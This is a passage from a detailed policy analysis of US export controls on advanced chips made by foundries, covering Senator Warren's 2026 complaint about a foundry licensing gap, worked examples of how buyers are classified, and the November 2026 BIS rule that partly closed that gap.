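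The foundry sends the form to BIS with a quarterly report, which identifies each authorized designer and lists the relevant chips and quantities sold. The first report was due on May 31, 2025, less than three weeks after Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

Warren's fifth request covers these reports and forms, but they may be less useful than she hopes. Foundries have to report only on authorized designers. A buyer headquartered in Singapore or Malaysia could not have that status, because neither country is in the eligible groups. If such a buyer obtained its chips based on a transistor count, the foundry would not have to report it. The records could show whether foundries were complying with the rule, and might expose a front company in Taiwan or an allied country, but they would probably omit many of the intermediaries that worry her most.

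Authorized status was originally automatic until April 13, 2026. After that, a designer would also have to apply for approval, and would keep its authorized status for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), a final rule that took effect on April 7, moved the April 13 deadline to December 31, 2026. BIS said companies needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process the applications. A designer that applied on the last day would remain authorized until June 29, 2027, unless BIS approved it sooner.

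The extension was convenient for designers, but it postponed when BIS would have to vet them. In the meantime, the government relied on foundries to screen these customers and report on them. The extension also shows that BIS was still maintaining the Foundry Due Diligence Rule almost eleven months after it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

### A worked example

Suppose a Malaysian company, neither approved nor authorized, asks a foundry in Taiwan in mid-2026 to make a 190-square-millimetre logic die. The foundry uses a process more advanced than 16/14 nanometres, so it must presume the chip falls under 3A090.a. If the process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, the estimate for the die is 19 billion transistors.

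The company plans to sell a product that contains one of these dies. The approved OSAT company that will package it attests that the finished product will have about 19 billion transistors. This is below 30 billion, so the foundry has overcome the presumption and does not need a 3A090.a licence. It must still check whether the Entity List or another restriction applies.

Suppose the company now wants to put two of the dies, identical to those in the smaller product, in one package. The estimate is then 38 billion transistors. The foundry checks the layout file and finds that each die has 17 billion, so the total is 34 billion, which is still over the limit. The foundry must treat the dies as 3A090.a and comply with the licence requirements for that class. (Warren and Kessler disagree about whether BIS was still enforcing a licence requirement for Malaysia.) Under the rule as first written,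 the same package could have overcome the presumption in 2027 if it had no HBM, because the limit would then have been 35 billion.

The Malaysian company might produce a datasheet showing that its larger product performs only 150 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This gives a score of 1,200, well below the 3A090.a levels, but the foundry cannot rely on the datasheet because the company has no recognised status. The foundry could accept the same datasheet from an authorized designer in Taiwan, despite the chip's 34 billion transistors, but would have to report the sale to BIS. If the datasheet showed 600 trillion operations per second, the score would be 4,800 and the chip would fall under 3A090.a regardless of who designed it.

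The foundry's main difficulty is finding out what happens to the dies after they leave its factory. The OSAT company can tell the foundry whether the package will contain one die or two, but if it lies, or if someone later changes the packaging plan, the foundry may never find out.

### The industry's objections

In comments submitted in March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted that export controls were necessary but argued that this rule covered too many harmless chips and was unworkable in places. The association's members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue.

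The association's broadest request was an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI models. This is reasonable for a chip that will be packaged alone. But if BIS applied the exemption to individual dies, a customer could combine four dies of 9 billion transistors each into a package of 36 billion, the sort of evasion the rule was meant to prevent. The association partly anticipated this problem with a fallback proposal to exempt only chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as connections between dies.

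The association also wanted exemptions for prototypes and test chips. Customers often share a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a foundry makes its dies, to try out new designs cheaply. Each may receive only a few hundred dies, which the association considered too few to support AI applications. In case BIS insisted on some control, the association suggested capping the exemption at 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. It also asked BIS to exempt chips that a foundry makes to test its own process and gets back after packaging. These requests seem fairly safe, although BIS would have to prevent customers from placing many small orders under different names.

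The association's best objection concerned timing. A foundry that relies on an OSAT company's transistor count needs the attestation before it ships the wafer, when the OSAT company can only attest to what it plans to make. The association proposed dropping the attestation when a foundry ships to an approved OSAT company. That would solve the timing problem but also remove the check on how many dies go into the package. Requiring a provisional statement before shipment and a final count afterwards would have been better.

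The association also asked BIS not to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the foundry manufacture the chip evenly. The rule does not name them, but it requires companies that use the layout file to count "both active and passive" transistors, which could well include dummies. For a chip with close to 30 billion transistors, counting them could decide whether the foundry needs a licence.

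The association also asked BIS to extend a company's approved status to its subsidiaries. For OSAT companies, it proposed that a parent's attestation be enough even when the packaging takes place in a D:5 country. BIS had good reason to be wary of this, because a trustworthy parent may still have limited control over a plant in China, and BIS had refused to let foundries rely on their own packaging there.

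Finally, the association urged BIS to quickly publish answers to common questions about the rule. BIS amended the presumption in April 2026, but it changed only the designers' deadline and resolved none of these objections.

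## Whether non-enforcement opened a gap

Warren's argument about foundries has five steps, which she sets out in two paragraphs of the letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee:

1. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule makes a foundry presume that a chip belongs to class 3A090.a, but does not itself require a licence.
2. The class matters only if another rule requires a licence to send 3A090.a chips to the buyer in question.
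3. For buyers in most of the world, that other rule was the AI Diffusion Rule.
4. BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025.
5. An unvetted buyer in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia can therefore have advanced chips made without a US licence.

These steps are a fairly sound reading of the regulations. But Warren overstates what the United States lost, and there is little public evidence that chips have reached China this way.

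### Where the licence requirement comes from

Warren's first step is right about how the Foundry Due Diligence Rule works. The rule only requires foundries to treat a chip as 3A090.a and to meet the licence requirements for that class. It puts many more chips into the class, but other parts of the EAR determine which destinations and buyers need a licence. At least one law firm appears to disagree with Warren. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* describes the rule as imposing "a broader license requirement" on foundries and OSAT companies. "Broader" fairly describes the effect, but if the rule imposed the requirement by itself, foundries would still need licences whatever happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) attributes the worldwide requirement to the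 two January 2025 rules "together", which is about right.

A more serious objection is that BIS never announced that it would stop enforcing the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry could reasonably conclude that the worldwide requirement still applied to its own exports, because without that requirement the presumption has very little effect on most third-country buyers. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, urged BIS to confirm this reading in a letter to Kessler dated August 6, 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He wrote that many in the semiconductor industry "already appear to have adopted" it. He also recognised that foundries could read the May 2025 announcement the other way and called the result a "regulatory ambiguity", whereas Warren calls it a loophole.

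Warren goes too far when she writes that Commerce "stripped" the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of the licence requirement that made it effective. BIS still required licences for 3A090.a chips going to China and some other countries. The presumption worked as BIS had intended for those orders, so any gap would concern buyers elsewhere.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The AI Diffusion Rule would still have allowed third-country buyers to get advanced chips. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS would have presumed approval of licence applications until a country's imports reached a set allocation, and denied applications after that. For arms-embargoed countries, BIS would have presumed denial whatever the quantity.

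The rule also gave exporters several ways to avoid applying for a licence for each shipment. One licence exception covered exports to 18 allies and partners, another covered chip development, production and storage outside the arms-embargoed countries, and a third allowed limited amounts of computing power to be exported to the same range of destinations. Data centre operators could apply for a standing authorisation to build in many countries. The rule also introduced controls on the model weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) of the most advanced closed AI models, starting with those trained using at least 10^26 computational operations.

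These exceptions would have been less useful to an unvetted chip designer in Malaysia, because the Foundry Due Diligence Rule reserved two of them for chips from approved or authorized designers. The foundry would probably have had to apply for a licence, so BIS would have learned who wanted the chips and could have asked questions, set conditions or refused. But BIS would have started from a presumption of approval as long as Malaysia was within its allocation.

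The AI Diffusion Rule's requirements never took effect in practice. Commerce announced its non-enforcement policy two days before the main compliance date, and GAO notes that some provisions would not have bound exporters until January 2026. BIS wrote in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

The United States therefore lost a safeguard that was about to take effect. Warren is wrong in an important respect when she writes that the decision "brings the United States back to the very circumstances" in which Huawei obtained its chips. When TSMC made those chips, a foundry could classify a design largely on the customer's word. In July 2026, a foundry had to presume that an advanced chip was export-controlled unless better evidence showed otherwise, and BIS enforced the resulting licence requirement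 if the chip was going to China.

The Huawei case is also a weak example of a third-country loophole, because Sophgo was Chinese. Moolenaar values the wafers TSMC made for Sophgo at roughly $500 million. If Sophgo had placed the same order in July 2026, TSMC would have needed a licence unless the package had few enough transistors to overcome the presumption. A worldwide requirement would have added little, since the order already came from China.

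Warren's concern makes more sense as a prediction. If foundries examine Chinese orders more closely, a Chinese company has a stronger reason to order through a front outside China. The Huawei case shows that such a company will use an intermediary and that a foundry can fail to notice, but not that Huawei used an intermediary outside China.

### What BIS was still enforcing in July 2026

Commerce had not repealed the AI Diffusion Rule when Warren wrote. In one version of its May 2025 press release, Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission, and in another it said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. It also argued that the announcement merely informed the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO rejected that argument, partly because Commerce had said that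 non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

A foundry that shipped without a licence was therefore relying on BIS's promise not to enforce a regulation that still applied. The law firm Pillsbury wrote after the GAO decision that companies had to make "risk-based decisions for compliance". A cautious foundry might apply for a licence in case a later administration took a different view. In 2025, however, Baker McKenzie had advised in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that the announcement appeared to restore the regulations to what they were before the AI Diffusion Rule. On that reading, a foundry did not need a licence for most third-country buyers.

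BIS largely confirmed this reading on July 14, 2026, in an unlikely place. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) is a BIS rule that mainly makes it easier to export sensitive goods to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In its preamble, BIS acknowledged that the EAR "specifies a worldwide license requirement" for 3A090.a chips and related items. It then stated that it was enforcing the requirement only for:

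- destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless they also belong to A:5 or A:6, two groups made up largely of US allies and partners; and
- companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the companies themselves are located.

D:4 lists countries that raise missile technology concerns, and D:1 lists countries that raise broader national security concerns. Singapore and Malaysia are in none of the three D groups. BIS made no exception for exports by foundries.

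BIS published the rule on the day of the House testimony that Warren found insufficient. In it, BIS answered her question about the worldwide requirement by saying that it was enforcing only part of that requirement. She does not cite the rule, although it is better evidence for her fourth step than anything in her letter. It also makes Moolenaar's preferred reading harder to defend. BIS may not have been thinking about foundries when it wrote a preamble about the UAE, but a company looking for permission to ship without a licence would find very clear support there.

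The same rule shows how easily BIS could have closed the gap, so Warren's complaint that it had "every opportunity" to act is fair. The rule moved the UAE from group D:4 to A:5, which would have taken the country outside the area where BIS was enforcing the requirement. To avoid this, BIS announced that it would continue to enforce the requirement for the UAE, except for government agencies and approved companies. It needed no new licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, because the worldwide one was still in the regulations. BIS could have made a similar announcement about foundries, as Moolenaar proposed in August. His alternative was for BIS to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for exports by foundries and OSAT companies.

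### Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries

The May 2025 announcement also caused confusion about a different group of buyers, the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Reports about this problem often appear alongside Warren's argument, and it is easy to confuse the evidence for the two.

Since November 17, 2023, BIS had required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company was located elsewhere. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement into its new worldwide licence requirement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes this move between sections of the EAR. When Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement still applied.

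On May 31, 2026, BIS stated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that companies with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever they were. The bureau was responding to questions from companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

BIS's June 17 follow-up, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), contains only one question: whether the May guidance applied only to chips and directly related computing products, or also to other classes of product containing those chips. BIS answered that it applied to all of them. Warren is right that the sheet contains nothing specific to foundries, which makes its original file name, "fdd-faqs", more curious.

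Whether there had been a real gap is disputed. BIS presented its guidance as clarifying a requirement that dated from 2023. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says Trump officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap. It also describes an 18-month enforcement gap, but the guidance came only about twelve and a half months after the May 2025 announcement. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) more cautiously calls it a "potential loophole" that Commerce had created.

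The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was more certain. Its policy brief *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) says that US firms may have sold an "untold number" of high-end chips. The brief bases this partly on BIS's decision to let companies keep operating chips they had already bought. That inference is reasonable, since BIS would have had little reason to mention such chips if it thought there were none, but the decision doesn't show how many there were.

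Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* relays a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy chips. Its headline puts the number of chips at hundreds of thousands, although the article says nobody knows how many servers were shipped this way. The estimate covers finished products from companies such as Nvidia and AMD, not chips that foundries made to order for disguised Chinese buyers.

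The two problems also differ in whether the government gave up a safeguard already in force. Exporters had had to comply with the subsidiary requirement for about a year and a half before May 2025, so any company that stopped applying for licences was dropping an existing safeguard, whereas no one yet had to comply with the worldwide requirement.

The problems do overlap when a Chinese subsidiary orders chips of its own design. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote their June 8 letter about such orders. According to the Miami Herald, they said that controls offered no meaningful protection if a company could get around them through "fabrication orders placed at the world's most advanced foundry."

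The May guidance should in principle cover this case, because the licence requirement depends on the buyer's parent, whether the seller is Nvidia or TSMC. But the guidance applies only to advanced chips. If a foundry thought BIS had also stopped enforcing the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, it might accept the subsidiary's own account of the chip's performance and conclude that the guidance did not apply. The senators therefore had good reason to ask BIS to address foundries directly.

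### An order with a hidden Chinese backer

In the earlier example, the foundry had to treat the dies in the Malaysian company's two-die package as 3A090.a. In a variation of that example, a Chinese AI company is secretly paying for the order and will receive the finished chips. The Malaysian company's ownership records name only a local investor, and the packaging will take place in Malaysia.

The foundry first checks the destination. The EAR as written require a licence for Malaysia, but BIS has announced that it is not enforcing that requirement. The foundry then checks the buyer, whose headquarters are in Malaysia and whose records show no Chinese parent. It finds no requirement that BIS is enforcing, so it can ship the dies without applying for a licence.

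Under these conditions, the foundry has little reason to try to overcome the presumption. The datasheets and transistor counts are meant to show that a chip is not 3A090.a, which for this buyer no longer affects whether BIS expects a licence. The foundry also does not have to complete the 21-question screening form, because the Malaysian company cannot be an authorized designer. It must still check the Entity List and investigate any red flags. A careful foundry might complete the form anyway, but the government would not necessarily learn of the order.

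Kessler told the House committee that supplying a Chinese front company would violate US controls. He is right if the Chinese AI company is the buyer's ultimate parent, because the foundry then needed a licence from the start. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that an exporter knew it was breaking the rules. The threat of a penalty gives foundries a good reason to investigate who owns their customers, but it does not help them detect ownership that is well hidden.

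His answer is less complete if the Chinese company provides the money but does not own the buyer. The buyer then has no Chinese parent, and the foundry's shipment to Malaysia may not break any requirement BIS was enforcing, provided the foundry does not know that the chips will go on to China. The violation comes later, when the Malaysian company sends them there without a licence. BIS would have to discover a shipment that both companies want to hide.

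By contrast, the foundry would need a licence to sell the same dies to a Malaysian subsidiary that discloses its Chinese parent, and after May 31, 2026 it could not plausibly claim to be unsure of this. The following table compares several buyers of a chip that the foundry must treat as 3A090.a, assuming no licence exception applies.

| Buyer | EAR as written | As BIS enforced them in July 2026 |
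|---|---|---|
| Company in China | Licence required | Licence required |
| Malaysian subsidiary with a declared Chinese parent | Licence required | Licence required |
| Malaysian company with a hidden Chinese parent | Licence required | Licence required, but the foundry may not realise it |
| Malaysian company with Chinese funding but no Chinese parent | Licence required | No licence, unless the foundry knows the chips will go to China |
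| Independent Malaysian company | Licence required | No licence |

If BIS had enforced the requirement as written, the foundry would have had to apply in every case. BIS could have compared the Malaysian company's name, owners and plans with intelligence that no foundry has. This would have helped most with the two disguised buyers, which a foundry is least able to identify by itself. Enforcement would also have required a licence application for every independent company, and BIS was already slow to process applications.

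Even then, a convincing front company might have received a licence, given the presumption of approval. It could also have avoided the licence requirement by ordering the smaller product, with one die and 19 billion transistors, and secretly having someone combine the dies later. That product overcomes the presumption that a chip falls under 3A090.a, so the foundry would not have needed a 3A090.a licence whether or not BIS enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The loophole Warren describes exists on paper, but closing it would have left other ways to deceive a foundry.

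### Evidence that chips reached China this way

Warren's main evidence is press reporting. Her opening paragraph quotes the June 23 Politico Pro report by Ari Hawkins, which said that the foundry loophole "may be allowing an unknown number of high-end semiconductors to reach Beijing". That wording describes only a possibility. The headline, which said that Commerce had "nixed" tighter guidance for chipmakers, is more damaging to BIS. If it is accurate, officials had considered the problem and decided against a fix, so the gap was no longer inadvertent by June 2026. Even so, the headline does not show that any foundry had supplied a disguised Chinese buyer.

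Warren also writes that "outside experts have raised this exact issue". Her footnote cites a June 4 Bloomberg article, but its headline is about Chinese firms buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which sounds much more like the subsidiary problem. Elsewhere she cites an X post by Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, in connection with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule and the renamed question sheet.

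Moolenaar's letter supports her legal argument more strongly than either of these. He approved of the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its side effects. He still concluded that foundries might think the decision freed them from the licence requirement. Alper similarly reported that the decision had added to uncertainty about whether BIS would enforce the foundry rule.

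Moolenaar, however, wrote in his letter that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the Foundry Due Diligence Rule from the start. He did not explain the basis for this, but it is plausible for TSMC, which faced a possible penalty over the Sophgo orders and had good reason to be careful. If foundries were applying for licences that BIS did not insist on, BIS's enforcement policy left a gap that they did not use.

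A later report appears to support Warren, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements it describes. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that, after the November 2026 rule took effect, a source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been able to use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 19.

The article describes a different route from the one Warren had in mind. The customers were openly Chinese and did not rely on a third-country front. TSMC could check the computing power and other characteristics of certain Chinese designs and make the chips without a licence if they fell outside the US controls. Enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule would not have closed this route, because its worldwide requirement covered only chips in the controlled classes. The article does show that Chinese designers could still get advanced manufacturing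 in 2026.

The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because the gap could have been used without BIS having much record of it. A foundry that sees no need for a licence does not apply to BIS for one, and it does not have to include a buyer without authorized status in its quarterly reports. The Sophgo orders came to light through a teardown, not a licence file. Moolenaar evidently did not know of a case, because he asked BIS to brief his staff by August 31 on its investigations into possible diversion and on whether it had found any.

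## How the administration responded

There is no public sign that Commerce gave the committee the records Warren demanded. In November 2026 it changed the policy she had objected to, although her letter was probably not the main reason.

### Whether Commerce answered the letter

BIS did not respond to press questions when Warren published her letter on July 23. The August 7 deadline then passed, and as of December 5, 2026, neither Commerce nor Warren appears to have published a reply, a refusal or any of the records.

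Commerce may still have shared records privately, for example by letting committee staff read the foundries' confidential reports at the department, and the public might never hear of it. But Warren could have announced that Commerce had complied, and she would have had good reason to publicise an outright refusal. The lack of any announcement suggests that BIS either ignored the letter or was still negotiating with committee staff over what to produce.

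The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary and Kessler's superior, had agreed "to voluntarily testify" before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. But Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, had threatened to compel him to appear, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*. The committee wants to question Lutnick about Nvidia, but Warren could also use the public hearing to ask what happened to her July request.

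### The defence of Kessler's record

The administration has publicly defended Kessler, but only in general terms. On July 9, eight days before the date on Warren's letter, the White House responded to a Politico report in which former officials complained that decisions were late and BIS had stalled, which might let thousands of advanced chips reach Beijing. According to the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026), the White House said the anonymous leaks only proved that the official in charge was decisive and an important asset. This reply did not address the complaint about delays.

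Commerce defended Kessler again in December, after Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him in an Axios interview of doing all he could to get Nvidia around the controls and of ignoring smuggling and loopholes. The department answered that "Kessler has made export controls stronger than ever before" and that Lutnick had full confidence in him, according to Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026).

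Commerce's claim is hard to accept as it stands. The administration had loosened controls on China, the country that mattered most, by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips there. The best evidence for the claim is the November rule, which tightened controls elsewhere. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's own agency, announced that the rule had been directed and written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." If the announcement is accurate, Kessler can take only limited credit for the rule.

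### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect three days later. It removed the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips from the EAR, along with most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Foundries that ship these chips to most countries without a licence therefore no longer have to rely on BIS's promise not to enforce the requirement.

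The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the advanced-computing "foreign direct product rule", which brings certain foreign-made chips under the Export Administration Regulations. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the combination a major development.

The rule replaces the worldwide licence requirement with a list of destinations. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as they did before the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Exporters still need a licence to supply buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5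 country, wherever those buyers are.

The licence requirement for the five added countries does not cover chips for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the shipments. Stan says the reports are monthly. American cloud companies with data centres in Malaysia, for example, do not have to seek a licence for every delivery, but the government may learn of those deliveries only afterwards.

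The rule also makes it harder for foundries to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is 3A090.a. According to Lee (2026) in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, a transistor count from the foundry or an approved OSAT company is no longer enough if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five added countries. Such a designer needs approved or authorized status. In its summary of the rule, BIS mentions only where designers are "located", but Morrison Foerster agrees with Lee that the parent's headquarters also matter.

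Lee says the change is meant to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting their designs into chips that fall below the transistor limit. It also affects many innocent customers. According to Lee, the counting options were mainly useful to small and medium-sized designers without approved status. If a Singapore start-up designs a harmless 16-nanometre chip with five billion transistors, the foundry now needs a licence to send it the chip unless BIS approves the start-up or it has a US parent. Lee also reports that six of the 24 approved OSAT companies are South Korean.

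BIS will probably have to process more applications as a result, and it was already slow. The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that the presumption covers too many harmless chips is therefore more persuasive for designers in these countries than it was in 2025.

The rule mainly covers remote access. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies from D:5 countries or Macau with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to 2,500 chips that each score 4,800. This is a substantial change, because BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that the EAR did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

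### The hidden-backer order under the new rule

In the earlier example, a Chinese AI company secretly paid for a Malaysian company's order of a two-die processor, and the foundry in Taiwan could ship the dies without a licence. Suppose the Chinese company now places the same order through a Singapore company that is neither approved nor authorized, with packaging again in Malaysia.

The foundry must presume the dies are 3A090.a. It cannot rely on a transistor count because the designer is in Singapore, and it cannot rely on the designer's datasheet either. It therefore needs a licence to send the dies to Malaysia, and the finished chips need one to go on to Singapore. This requirement applies even if the foundry does not discover the Chinese backer. BIS can check the Singapore company against its intelligence before any dies leave Taiwan, although a convincing front company might still get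 a licence.

The rule also stops the backer from ordering the smaller, one-die product and secretly having someone combine the dies later. The low transistor count no longer helps an unapproved designer in Singapore, so the foundry needs a licence for that product too.

Suppose the backer instead uses a company in the Philippines, which is on none of the lists, and moves the packaging there too, since the foundry would still need a licence to send the dies to Malaysia. The foundry can use a transistor count for this designer, but the two-die package contains 34 billion transistors, which is over the 30 billion limit. The dies are therefore still 3A090.a, but exporting them to the Philippines does not require a licence. The foundry sees no Chinese parent in the ownership records and ships the dies without telling BIS.

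The outcome for the Philippine company is the same as it would have been in July, but even a cautious foundry now has no reason to apply for a licence just in case.

The following table compares the results for a chip that the foundry must treat as 3A090.a, assuming the foundry delivers it to the buyer's own country and no licence exception applies.

| Buyer | As BIS enforced the EAR in July 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
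|---|---|---|
| Independent Singapore company | No licence | Licence required |
| Singapore company with a US parent | No licence | No licence, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| Singapore company with a hidden Chinese parent | Licence required, but the foundry may not realise it | Licence required because of the destination |
| Singapore company with Chinese funding but no Chinese parent | No licence, unless the foundry knows the chips will go to China | Licence required because of the destination |
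| Philippine company with a hidden Chinese parent | Licence required, but the foundry may not realise it | Unchanged |
| Philippine company with Chinese funding but no Chinese parent | No licence, unless the foundry knows the chips will go to China | Unchanged |

BIS has largely closed the foundry gap in Singapore and Malaysia, the two countries Warren's argument was mainly about, but the gap remains open in unlisted countries. Even a Singapore company might avoid the licence requirement by having its chips packaged in Taiwan and delivered to an unlisted country. The foundry would still have to treat the chips as 3A090.a, but neither the destination nor the company's apparent ownership would make a licence necessary.

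How much this matters depends on how easily a Chinese company can move its front company to another country. Registering one there is cheap. It is harder to explain why a company needs thousands of AI processors in a country with few data centres or chip designers, and a careful foundry might ask questions. But the unlisted countries also include close US allies, where a large order would look normal. Commerce can add a country to the list once it finds a problem, but foundries have to report only on authorized designers, so BIS might take a long time to find out.

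The rule may improve foundries' own checks. BIS wrote that foreign foundries must do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS tied this duty to the new data-centre control, so a foundry's duties are less clear when a customer says the chips are for something else. Better checks could expose a poorly hidden parent company, but a backer that owns no shares and pays through an intermediary would be much harder to find.

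### Whether the rule answers Warren

BIS does not present the rule as a reply to Warren. Its press announcement discusses only remote access, not the foundry changes. BIS says in the rule's summary that the foundry changes give the government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that want to use advanced chip production elsewhere. That is close to what Warren wanted, but BIS does not concede that its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule created a gap. It describes the repeal as formalising what it announced in May 2025.

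The rule falls short of what the decision's critics had proposed. Warren's argument implied a worldwide licence requirement for foundry exports, which was also one of Moolenaar's proposals. The list of countries is a reasonable compromise if diversion is concentrated in a few places, since most foreign buyers don't need a licence. It is less convincing as a response to front companies, which can choose where to register.

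The timing suggests the Huang affair influenced the rule more than Warren's letter did. BIS filed the rule four months after the date of her letter but only 18 days after the first *New York Times* report about Huang. Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Three days before the filing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Treasury was then credited with writing the rule, so the rule may show other parts of the administration overruling Commerce more than Commerce changing its mind.

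The affair probably does not explain everything in the rule, however. Wiley calls it "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had generally expected some of the changes but not others. At 132 pages, the rule would also have been a lot to write in 18 days. The foundry provisions have little to do with Huang, because Megaspeed bought finished Nvidia chips and did not need a foundry. Someone in the administration had evidently been thinking about the problem that Warren, Moolenaar and Senators Banks and Kim had raised. Their letters may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that they did. The drafts and internal assessments that Warren requested in her sixth item might show whether BIS had considered similar changes before July.

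BIS could probably have acted sooner. Commerce relied on ECRA to issue the rule without first asking for public comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It had the same power in July 2026 and in May 2025, so the usual rulemaking process does not explain the delay. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still revise the foundry provisions.

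The administration also addressed a complaint in Warren's July 29 letter that BIS had stopped adding companies to the Entity List. On November 23, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, three of them with "Megaspeed" in their names, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Foundries can check customers against these names, but the list will not include new front companies.

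Two weeks earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had extended its suspension of a 2025 rule that would have applied the Entity List's restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies. BIS first suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. The suspension makes little difference for 3A090.a chips if the affiliate has a Chinese parent, because selling those chips to such a buyer already requires a licence. It matters more for less powerful chips, which a listed company might obtain through an unlisted affiliate.

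White House adviser Kevin Hassett said on November 29 that the government would tighten controls if chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). Warren's requests could help establish whether chips that foundries made to order had reached China. The November rule does not require BIS to investigate orders that foundries filled during the 18 months after the agency stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. The licence files and BIS's letters to companies would show which of those orders the agency knew about and what it had told the foundries to do.

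## The November 2026 requests about Nvidia and Megaspeed

In November 2026, members of Congress sent the administration a second round of letters about AI chip exports. These letters mainly concerned Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and had little to do with foundries. Warren co-signed one of them, but she asked officials only to keep their records, whereas in July she had demanded to see them.

### The spying allegation

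The *New York Times* reported on October 29 that US officials had concluded that a top Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset who passed information to Beijing. According to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), officials were already examining whether she had steered Nvidia chips to China when surveillance revealed her close relationship with Jensen Huang. A week later the newspaper reported that China's main intelligence agency had recruited her, according to Moon's *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (2026).

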